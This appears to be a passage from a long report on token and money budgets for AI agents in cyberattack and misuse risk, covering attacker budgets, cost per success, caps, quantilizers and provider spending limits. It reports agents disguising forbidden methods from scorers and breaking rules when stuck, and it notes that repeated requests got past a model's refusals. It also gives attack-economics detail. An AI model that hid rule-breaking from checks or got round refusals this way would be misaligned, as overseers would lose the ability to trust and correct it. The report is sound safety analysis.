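Rewarding every report of failure would cause a different problem. With r = 0.1, an agent would do better to give up at once on any task it had less than a 10% chance of solving, including some that a long run could solve. Trainers can reduce this effect by rewarding these reports only on tasks they have deliberately made impossible. The agent then gains nothing by giving up on a task that is merely hard, although it still has to judge whether a task is hard or impossible.

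Penalties can also backfire if detection is unreliable. OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to fail them for using a forbidden method, so many tried to disguise it. A developer who trains agents to give up should therefore check that honest reports of failure become more common, not only that detected violations become rarer.

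## Estimating the budget an attacker can afford

A success curve covers many budgets, so to reach a verdict, an assessor must decide which ones a real attacker could afford. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model can look safe in a limited test and become unsafe once an adversary with a financial motive applies more computation. Cerruti wants evaluators to estimate risk at several levels of effort and to state the relevant conditions with every safety claim. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposed that developers' rules for deciding when a model is dangerous should also account for realistic high-compute use.

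### From an attacker to a number of attempts

To set a budget, the assessor needs to know who the attacker is, how much money and time they have, which models they can use and what a run costs. If an attacker has money M and time T, and can run w copies at once, each costing c and lasting τ hours, then

affordable attempts = the smaller of M / c and w × T / τ

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break into Zero Energy. At those rates, someone with $10,000 and one week could pay for 59 runs, but a single copy of the model would finish only ten of them in time. With six or more copies running in parallel, money rather than time would limit the number of runs.

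There is no agreed scale of attackers' budgets. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* treats operations costing $100 to $1,000 as within reach of groups with few resources. The two larger budgets in this table are assumptions.

| Attacker | Money for one target | Runs at $10 each | Success rate per run that gives a 95% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or small gang | $1,000 | 100 | 3% |
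| Organized criminal group | $100,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| State-backed group | $10 million | 1 million | 0.0003% |

The budget of an attacker who wants profit depends as much on the target's value as on the attacker's savings, because continuing is profitable as long as a success is worth more than it costs. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that ransomware alone takes more than a billion dollars a year from its victims.

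Evaluators can rarely match such budgets. Showing that a success rate is below 0.03% takes about 10,000 runs without a success, so the test would cost as much as the attack. Evaluators also spread their money over many tasks. Five $10 runs on each of 100 tasks cost $5,000 in total but only $50 per task, while the small gang in the table can spend $1,000 on a single target. Limited access to models is another obstacle. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that researchers often share one rate-limited connection to a model and reach its usage caps before they can finish a thorough test.

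### Cost per success

An attacker whose runs succeed with probability p has (1 − p)/p failures on average before the first success. If a successful run costs s and a failed run costs f, the total cost divided by the number of successes is

cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) / p

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. The model solved a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $224. The other challenge required it to move through a network and exploit a known flaw, and it succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, even though the success rates look low.

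These are averages, and an attacker who has spent the average amount still has about a 37% chance of not having succeeded. A 95% chance of success would cost about $670 for the first challenge and $2,800 for the second. The estimates are also uncertain when successes are rare. For example, one success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

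If no run succeeds, the 3/n rule still implies, at 95% confidence, that the cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 costs at least $3,300 per success, while a task abandoned after $2 might cost less than a dollar per success. This is why Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent on unsolved tasks.

When a failed try can end the attack, the chance of success within a few tries matters more than the cost per success. Irregular gives the example of a skilled, often state-backed group attacking one particular live system.

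The limit on each run also affects the cost. Let S(t) be the success rate with a limit of t tokens, and suppose runs stop when they succeed. The average run then uses K(t) tokens, and each success takes C(t):

K(t) = ∫ (1 − S(u)) du, for u from 0 to t

C(t) = K(t) / S(t)

C is high at first because an agent has to read and explore before it can succeed. Setting the derivative to zero shows that C is lowest where

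(1 − S(t)) / S′(t) = C(t)

The left side is the number of extra tokens needed for each extra success. Extending the runs lowers C(t), the average number of tokens per success, while the left side is below C(t), and raises it once the left side is above, so the curve is U-shaped. AISI and Irregular both found this shape on their harder tasks. They attribute the rise to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve.

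AISI's illustration of 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million gives the following figures, if success rises with the logarithm of the limit:

| Limit per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8.2% | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 129 million |

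The cheapest limit here is about 3 million tokens, but this is an average over many tasks, and the successes at that limit come mostly from the easier ones. Someone attacking a particular target needs the curve for that target, which may have a much higher minimum.

### Why 25 restarts do not promise 72%

Twenty-five independent runs of 2 million tokens use the same 50 million tokens as one long run. With a 5% success rate per run, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%, which is more than twice the long run's 30%.

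That figure is right only if every task has a 5% success rate. If the rate varies between tasks, 72% is too high, as these sets of tasks with the same average show:

| Success rates with 2 million tokens | Solved at least once in 25 runs |
|---|---|
| Every task at 5% | 72% |
| Half at 10%, half at 0 | 46% |
| Many tasks close to 0 (beta distribution, parameters 0.3 and 5.7) | 41% |
| A quarter at 20%, the rest at 0 | 25% |
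| One task in 20 always solved, the rest never | 5% |

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 72%, and the average alone doesn't show whether restarts solve more tasks than the long run. To find out, an evaluator can run each task 25 times with a limit of 2 million tokens and count the share of tasks solved at least once. For 100 tasks, this uses at most 5 billion tokens, the same as one long run on each. At AISI's average price of about $10 per long run, it would cost roughly $1,000.

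An evaluator who has only ten runs per task has to forecast the result of 25 runs from the spread of success rates across tasks. The evaluator has to make this forecast twice, once assuming that the tasks never solved are impossible and once without that assumption.

### Attackers who improve the agent

Independent restarts make no use of what an attacker can learn from failures. Wei and colleagues studied how far someone with a small budget could improve an agent without outside help. They tested five methods: more attempts, more turns per attempt, rewriting the prompt after each failure, training the model on its own successes, and having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

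The agent used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, to attempt 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high school students. It solved 58% of them with one attempt at each and up to 20 turns. Eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, cost less than $36 and raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

Rewriting the prompt worked best. After each failure, the model read the record and added advice to the task description for the next attempt. This solved more tasks than the same number of independent attempts, so even a correctly measured pass@k can understate what an attacker would achieve. Training the model on just 33 successful runs also helped on new tasks, but longer training made its attempts less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts.

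The 40% gain doesn't carry over to current models or real targets, because the exercises were easy and the model is old. Part of the gain also comes from repetition, since the baseline had only one attempt per task while the best methods had several. Rewriting the prompt after each failure requires a target that the attacker can reset. If a login page locks accounts after several failures, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks, which generally takes more computation.

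Such preparation is a fixed cost, so it pays off only with enough targets. If it costs F and lowers the cost per success from C₁ to C₂, it pays after

F / (C₁ − C₂) successes

An attacker who spends $10,000 to lower the cost per success from $100 to $20 recovers the money after 125 successes. An assessor can allow for such attackers by reducing the measured cost by a safety margin, as Irregular recommends. For an unskilled attacker who can't build a harness as good as the evaluator's, the real cost is higher than the measured cost.

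### What agent runs have cost

The prices of individual runs are low compared with the value of many targets:

| Test | Cost of a run |
|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| Irregular's cyber tasks, up to 1,000 turns | Under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most others, nearly $100 for a few |
| The Last Ones, 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
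| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Median $429 and 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Median $168 and 15.4 hours |

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so the median costs Constantin reports are probably close to the cost per success, though a few expensive runs could make the average higher. The 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 in some headlines are from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, as Thesis9 points out.

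A real attack could cost more, because an outside attacker would first have to gain or buy the foothold that the models started with, and an alert defender could force the attacker to start again. But an attacker with a better harness might pay less, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

Estimates based on list prices can be far too high. Breunig, who compared cybersecurity to Bitcoin's proof of work, put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Mythos Preview at $12,500. Blake Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* points out that this figure charges every token at the output price of $125 per million. Agents mostly read text, and the same run would cost $2,500 at the input price of $25 per million. Text that an agent re-reads usually costs even less.

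If a skilled attacker earns $100 an hour, the $168 spent on GPT-6.2 Astra would buy 1.7 hours of their time. At $25 an hour, it would buy 6.7 hours. A person would probably need longer than that to break into Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route, so the model is probably cheaper. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which comes to $2,000 at the higher wage. A run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, but this isn't a fair comparison because the model completes only about half of the steps.

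The saving matters less to a state that already employs experts than to someone who could never hire one. Irregular thinks the main potential change is that people who previously lacked the ability could carry out complex attacks at scale.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Fluid Attacks, a security company, cites an estimate that tokens from models at the level of GPT-4 have become 98% cheaper since late 2022. That is a 50-fold drop, with the price halving roughly every eight months. The estimate is loose, since GPT-4 came out only in March 2023. If the cost of attacks fell at the same rate, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost $1,000 in a little over two years.

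The newest models can cost more per token than older ones and still be cheaper to use. According to the website Falcon Internet, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 and $20, so Astra's tokens are 2.5 times as expensive. Irregular found Astra's successful runs substantially cheaper than Sol's, but its comparison assumed equal prices per token. At the listed prices, Astra is cheaper only if it uses less than 40% as many tokens as Sol, assuming a similar mix of input and output. OpenAI reports that Astra used far fewer output tokens than Sol to develop exploits for recent browser flaws, and succeeded much more often.

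The cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A judgment that an attack is too expensive therefore needs a date and a plan to repeat the test. Irregular also suggests reporting token counts so readers can recalculate the cost as prices change.

### Which models an attacker can use

A developer can monitor or ban users of a closed model, but anyone can run an open-weight model without such controls. An assessor therefore needs to know how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

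AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. DeepSeek sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

The lag was longer on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range.

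| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

The open-weight prices are the developers' advertised rates. AISI used other providers, so an attacker's costs may differ.

It's unclear how far 840 cheap runs can make up for a weaker model. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. By that estimate, DeepSeek's runs, which are about 71 times cheaper than Opus's, would offset a roughly 20-fold gap in training compute. But MIRI also found that larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, and The Last Ones is such a task.

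AISI couldn't tell whether the open-weight models stall because they lack the cyber skill for a particular step or because they can't keep a long plan going. The cause matters because a better harness might solve the second problem, but probably not the first.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open-weight model between March and June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of forecast, because its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

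Attackers can also use closed models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributes the lower costs of these attacks to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Resellers can give an attacker access to a closed model without an account in the attacker's own name, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a ban on known criminals will stop attackers from using it.

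According to the NCSC, the agents are cheap to run at scale, search exhaustively and learn from failures. They're also noisy and easy to detect, and they exploit familiar weaknesses. The rise is therefore evidence that attackers can already afford persistent agents, but not that they can carry out attacks as difficult as Zero Energy.

### Extrapolating beyond the tested budget

If an attacker can afford more than the evaluator tested, someone has to extend the success curve. For a curve that rises with the logarithm of the budget, the forecast for a budget B above the tested limit L is

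S(B) = S(L) + g × log₁₀(B / L)

where g is the gain per tenfold increase. In AISI's illustration, g is about 18 percentage points. The table shows how uncertain the forecasts would be if the two success rates came from 100 separate runs each.

| Tokens per run | Cost per run at the same rate | Forecast | 95% range from sampling error | If the curve has already levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
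| 500 million | $100 | 48% | 32% to 64% | 30% |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | 66% | 43% to 88% | 30% |

The ranges account for chance in the measurements but not for a change in the trend, which may cause a larger error. Success might level off just beyond the tested budget or rise faster once the agent gets past a difficult step. Evaluators can check the method on existing data by fitting the curve to results up to 10 million tokens, forecasting the result at 50 million and comparing the forecast with the measured result. A large error is a reason to distrust a forecast that extends the curve another fivefold.

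Some attackers repeat a harmful request until the model complies, and a larger budget buys more attempts. If each request costs one cent, $10,000 buys a million attempts, so a model that complies once in a million times would comply once on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful output, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the model's behavior over a much larger number of prompts.

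Pernice and Aranguri use a version of the model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. They blend the two versions in varying proportions, measure the rate of harmful answers in blends where it is high enough to estimate, and extrapolate the trend to the fully trained model. This took about a thirtieth as many runs as ordinary sampling. Developers usually have such a version, but outside evaluators may not. The method measures only how often a model complies, so it can't replace a success curve for a task the model is willing to attempt but can't yet finish.

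## Setting a cap

A cap can reduce harm because an agent that searches less has fewer chances of reaching a rare outcome. How much the cap helps depends on whether the harm would be accidental or intended by the user.

### Why a smaller search makes rare outcomes less likely

Suppose an agent produces n possible plans and carries out the one with the highest score. If each plan has a probability p of being harmful, the agent can choose a harmful one only if there is at least one among the n. The probability of that is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities, so

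probability of a harmful choice ≤ n × p

If one plan in a million is harmful, an agent that picks the best of 100 will choose a harmful plan at most 0.01% of the time, even if harmful plans always score highest. With 100,000 plans the maximum is 10%, and with a million it is 100%, which is no limit at all. An operator who cuts the number of plans by a factor of ten also cuts the maximum by a factor of ten, without knowing what the harmful plans look like.

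Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, used a similar guarantee in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Taylor's design, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how well they should serve the agent's goal and picks one at random from the top share q. Discarding the rest makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely, so an outcome with probability p in the base distribution now has probability at most p/q. Taylor showed that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. Harm here means harm that the agent's score doesn't measure, which Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, calls implicit loss.

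Picking the best of n random actions guarantees the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but the chosen action is slightly worse on average. The best of 10 random actions ranks at the 91st percentile on average, while a random action from the top 10% ranks at the 95th. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm does better than a quantilizer.

### Where the guarantee fails

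The n × p formula holds even if the samples aren't independent, as long as each one has a probability of at most p. A long run breaks this condition because the agent chooses each action based on what has already failed. In the earlier example of an agent that runs out of permitted ideas after 20 million tokens, an evaluator who measured the violation rate only up to that point would put the maximum for a run of 100 million tokens at 1%, when the actual chance was 33%.

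Harm can also come from a sequence of actions that are each ordinary. If an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each from the top 10% of its options, a particular sequence can become up to 10^20 times as likely as it is in the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably fast algorithm for simple models of them. But GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

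Nobody knows p for a real agent, either. To show that an agent picking the best of n samples does harm at most 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 300 × n harmless test samples by the rule of three, or 30,000 for n = 100. The evaluator also has to judge correctly whether each sample is harmful.

The guarantee offers little protection against misuse because it relies on harmful outcomes being rare in the base distribution. A user who asks for an attack makes them common, so the assessor needs the success curve for misuse.

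### What a cap buys when success grows with the logarithm of budget

In AISI's illustration of 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. Lowering the limit from L to B therefore gives

S(B) = S(L) − 5.4 × log₂(L / B)

The table compares this with the chance that an agent leaves the permitted route, assuming that the rate is a constant 0.1% per million tokens and that each run uses its whole budget.

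| Limit per run | Success at the attack | Chance of straying |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 30% | 4.9% |
| 25 million | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 17% | 1.0% |
| 5 million | 12% | 0.5% |
| 2 million | 5% | 0.2% |

Halving the limit prevents about half of the accidents but only 18% of the successful attacks. Preventing half of the attacks takes a sevenfold cut, and returning to 5% takes a 25-fold cut. If the rate of straying rises during a run, as it may when the agent is stuck, the first halving prevents more than half of the accidents. A per-run cap therefore works better against an agent that strays than against a user who wants the agent to attack. This advantage shrinks if the operator starts more runs.

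A fixed cap also loses its effect as models improve. The newest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested solved capture-the-flag tasks with about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest had needed a year before. If a new model needs a quarter of the tokens for every task, the effect is the same as doubling the cap twice, and the model regains 10.8 points. At that pace, efficiency gains would undo a 25-fold cut in a little over two years, even if the new models couldn't solve any additional tasks.

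### A cap between useful and dangerous work

An ideal cap would be higher than the budget needed for useful work and lower than the budget needed for an attack. For current agents, the gap between the two appears narrow. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow up to about 16 million tokens and those on TerminalBench up to about 7.3 million, while no model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

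A cap of 20 million tokens per run falls inside this gap. It would barely lower scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points, and it would have stopped every tested model from finishing the attack. Four problems limit how useful this result is.

**The cap leaves most of the cyber ability in place.** Only about 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and would complete about 11.5 with 20 million if its trend continued. An attacker may need only the steps it can complete under the cap.

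**Benchmarks understate how many tokens real work takes.** The engineer in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* used about 265,000 tokens per turn, so a 20-million-token cap would have stopped the agent after about 75 turns. AISI also describes MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. In that test, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

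Some useful work is hard to tell apart from an attack. A company that hires testers to break into its own network wants the agent to finish all 32 steps, and any token limit high enough to allow that would also let a criminal do the same.

**A more efficient model can remove the gap.** A model that needed a third fewer tokens would finish The Last Ones within 20 million. Lowering the cap would help only if token use on useful work fell at the same rate, which it hasn't. Token use fell by about three quarters on capture-the-flag tasks but by only about a fifth on SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows what another improvement of each size would do.

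| Task | Tokens now | After one more such improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, highest usual limit | 16 million | 13 million |
| The Last Ones, lowest successful budget | At least 30 million | At least 7.5 million |

The attack could then need fewer tokens than the software tests allow, and no single cap would separate the two. This projection is rough because it applies a trend from short cyber tasks to a long attack, and the trend counts only output tokens. But the two starting figures differ by less than a factor of two, so even a much smaller improvement would close the gap.

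An operator who only wants to limit an agent's accidents can choose a cap more easily, because it doesn't have to separate two kinds of task. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a guide for developers, recommends measuring how many tokens a representative set of tasks uses without a budget, then setting the initial budget at the 99th percentile. About one run in 100 would reach that limit, and the operator can review those runs individually.

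### What to limit

The best unit for a cap depends on what the agent could do to get more out of each unit.

| Limit on | What it restrains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The model's reading, reasoning and writing | Newer models need fewer, and a script that the agent starts uses none |
| Turns or attempts | The number of tries | The agent can put several actions into one turn |
| Clock time | The length of a run | Parallel copies and faster models do more in the same time |
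| Money | Everything the provider charges for | Falling prices let the same sum buy more |
| Parallel copies | The speed of a search | The same runs can take place one after another |
| Actions with outside effects | Logins, messages, purchases and changes to other systems | Preparation offline doesn't count |

Two token limits may count different things. Anthropic's task budget counts what the model writes and what its tools return, but doesn't count text again when the harness resends it. The 40-turn bug fix described earlier would use about 80,000 tokens of such a budget, although the model processes 2.38 million. A safety cap copied from one system to another could therefore be about 30 times too high.

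A limit on turns does not limit the number of actions, because an agent can pack several calls into one turn, which is legitimate and efficient. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, within a stated number of turns. The trained agents made about 1.9 calls to the apps per turn when they had 10 turns, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only to complete the task made about one call per turn, whatever the limit.

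A limit on each copy of an agent does little if the agent can start more copies. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, describes an optional setting in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that solves this by making all agents in a session share one token budget. By default, a token that a model reads counts a tenth as much toward the budget as one it writes.

Limits on outside actions come closest to limiting harm itself. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly tokens, from its external budget, which covers the money, time, warehouse stock and other resources its actions commit. An agent can cause a lot of damage with very few tokens. If each login attempt on a live network has a 1% chance of success, a limit of ten attempts keeps the chance that at least one succeeds to 9.6%, even if the agent has reasoned for a billion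 tokens beforehand. However, the reasoning could raise the 1%, and rehearsal on a copy of the network would raise it further. The operator also needs a system outside the agent's control that recognizes and counts such actions.

### What should happen at the limit

A hard stop is the most predictable option, but it can waste work or leave it half done. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, describes an agent researching a market under a deliberately low cap of ten cents. The agent stopped at 12 cents after 11 tool calls, before writing anything. It exceeded the cap because the system checks spending only between requests to the model. The session kept its files and conversation, so when the user raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83.

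OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a gentler stop for long-running goals. An agent that reaches its budget should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and obstacles, and suggest a next step. The software also stops prompting the agent to continue if a turn passes without a tool call, a simple sign that the agent is stuck.

Stopping a run when progress stalls could prevent accidents with less loss of useful work than a fixed limit, because agents often break rules after they get stuck. With the rising rate of violations used above, stopping at 20 million tokens, when the permitted ideas run out, would reduce the risk from 33% to 0.2%. A run that was still making progress could continue.

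A stall is hard to recognize in time. Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management, then replayed them and asked the model at each turn how much budget it still needed or whether the task was impossible. Stopping when the model answered "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But the models were consistently too optimistic. In failed runs, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget and warned of failure only in the last fifth. On the web searches, three of the five models never correctly identified a run that would fail.

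Training a model to make these judgments may be easier than getting them by asking. One small model predicted whether a run would succeed with 25.5% accuracy before fine-tuning and about 90% after. Until such training is common, an operator can use signs that don't depend on the agent's opinion, such as repeated answers, repeated edits to the same files or no new tests passed.

A human reviewer can extend a run that deserves more time, but the reviewer must have a reason to refuse. An operator worried about an agent's conduct can read what it has done and decide whether to extend the run. A user who wants an attack would approve every extension. Any limit that the user can set or remove, including a hard stop, wouldn't restrain them either.

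| | Agent that strays | User who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Useful as a backstop | Useful only if the provider sets it across the whole account |
| Stop when progress stalls | Well suited | Weak, since the user can restart the agent or give it a hint |
| Extension after review | Well suited, with the operator as reviewer | Useful only if the provider reviews the request |
| Limit on outside actions | Well suited | Useful only if the provider or the target enforces it |

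Review also takes time. If 80 of every 1,000 runs reach the cap and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers need 20 hours per 1,000 runs. They may start approving extensions without reading the records, and then the cap costs money without preventing anything.

### Agents that know their budget

An agent told to stay within a budget may still exceed it, so the instruction does not work as a cap. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites earlier research showing that language models often exceed a stated token limit when it is tight. Lamb and colleagues told their agents the total and remaining budget at every turn, but before further training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

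Training agents with penalties for overspending made them stay within the budget more often and solve more tasks within it, including on tasks and budget sizes they hadn't seen in training. No version complied perfectly. The version that complied best received a score of −1 whenever it overspent, even if it solved the task. It solved fewer tasks within the budget than a version that received zero for overspending, perhaps because it became too cautious near the limit. The models had 4 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, so the results may not carry over.

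An agent can also be more capable under a cap if it knows its budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of their remaining tool calls in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts.

| Calls allowed per tool | Agent sees the count | Correct answers | Searches used |
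|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 |

The informed agent did as well with a limit of 10 searches as the uninformed one did with a limit of 100, while using 40% fewer searches and costing 31% less. The savings were smaller than the tenfold difference in limits because the uninformed agent stopped after only 14 searches on average. At larger budgets, the informed agent kept improving after the uninformed one had levelled off.

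A test in which the agent doesn't know its limit can overstate how much a cap would reduce its ability. An attacker who knows the cap can state it in the prompt. Before relying on a cap, an evaluator should test the agent at that limit with a count it can see. The evaluator should also check whether the agent is more likely to break rules when its budget runs short, because these studies measured success and spending but not rule-breaking.

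### What providers offer and impose

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered ways to limit spending, but users set most of these limits for themselves.

| Control | Who sets it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic task budget | User | The model sees a countdown and tries to finish, but may exceed it |
| Anthropic session budget | User | The session pauses until the user raises or removes the limit |
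| OpenAI hard spend limit | User, by month | Requests fail until the user raises the limit or a new month begins |
| OpenAI usage limit | OpenAI, by account tier | Requests fail, and the user can ask for a higher limit |
| Google project cap | User, by month | Service stops, though charges can arrive late and agent sessions can overrun |
| Google tier cap | Google, by account tier | Service pauses for the whole billing account until the next month |

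Anthropic describes its task budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The minimum is 20,000 tokens, and a budget that is clearly too small can make the model refuse the task or stop early. The session budget, added in July 2026, is enforceable and includes usage by helper agents, but it doesn't limit how many sessions a user starts.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that a monthly limit stops traffic only if the user turns on hard enforcement, whereas a spending alert only sends a notification. Google's limits are also monthly, and Google's *Billing* warns that billing data can lag by about ten minutes. That delay could matter with a thousand copies of an agent running, though it matters little for one.

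Google's tier caps are the clearest example of a published limit that a user can't switch off. The cap is $250 a month for a new paying account. After short waiting periods, it rises to $2,000 for an account that has paid $100, and to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more for one that has paid $1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra needed $168 for a typical break-in to Zero Energy, so $250 would pay for one run, $2,000 for 11 and $20,000 for 119. Google upgrades accounts automatically, as Stephen and Babar (2026) explain in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. An attacker with enough money could therefore reach the highest tier about a month after the first payment. Customers who pay by invoice have no spending caps.

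Google says the caps prevent unexpected charges and keep the service available. Their size reflects a customer's payment record, and they aren't designed to stop an attack. The companies also impose rate limits, such as a maximum number of tokens per minute, but these slow an agent down without capping the total number of tokens it can use. At a million tokens per minute, for example, an agent could use 50 million in under an hour and 1.4 billion in a day.

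Other agent software often has no limit unless someone sets one. Docker's *Budget* says that Docker's agents run without a budget by default, though a user can cap money, tokens or working time. *Token Budget Overruns* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a researcher named Khan catalogued 63 incidents of agents overspending across 21 agent frameworks. Most of the frameworks counted tokens without enforcing a limit. An operator who relies on a budget setting should therefore check that the software stops the agent when the budget runs out, ideally by testing it with a tiny budget.

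### The cost to legitimate users and defenders

Attackers are probably a small share of users, so a cap that slightly lowers everyone else's success rate can prevent far more legitimate tasks than attacks. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 runs are attacks, and halving the limit from 50 to 25 million tokens lowers their success rate by 5.4 points. That prevents about one successful attack per 200,000 runs. If the other runs resemble SWE-Bench Pro and their success rate falls by 0.3 points, about 560 fewer tasks are completed for each attack prevented. If they resemble TerminalBench, where success was still rising by 2.8 points per doubling at the end of the test, about 5,100 fewer are completed.

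Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A failed software task may waste a few dollars and an hour of someone's time, while preventing a successful attack on a hospital could justify far more than 5,100 such failures. For a minor attack, the cap would do more harm than good. These figures also depend on attackers stopping at the limit rather than starting another run.

How much a cap would affect defenders depends on the work they do. In the experiment by Kassianik and colleagues, a larger budget hardly helped DeepSeek's model investigate security incidents, so a cap might hinder that work little. It might hinder defenders more when they search their own software for flaws, because their agent does much the same work as the attacker's and its success probably varies with budget in a similar way.

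Suppose an attacker and a defender search for the same flaw, each with AISI's illustrative success rates, and neither's success affects the other's. The attack works if the attacker finds the flaw and the defender doesn't.

| Attacker's limit | Defender's limit | Chance that only the attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens | 50 million | 21% |
| 2 million | 2 million | 5% |
| 50 million | 2 million | 28% |

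A cap on search budget protects the defender if it applies to both sides, but leaves the defender worse off than no cap if it applies only to them. In practice, similar models tend to find the same flaws, which lowers all three figures. If agents with equal budgets always found the same flaws, and a larger budget only added to them, the first two figures would fall to zero but the third would fall only to 25%. Defenders who have time to search before a program's release benefit even more from a large budget.

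A provider can reduce these drawbacks by keeping a low default and giving larger budgets to security teams whose identity and purpose it has checked. Tiers based on payment can't do this, since a criminal group may have a longer payment record than a hospital's security team. The provider also has to process requests quickly, because a defender dealing with a newly discovered flaw may need the larger budget the same day.

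## Checking whether a cap holds

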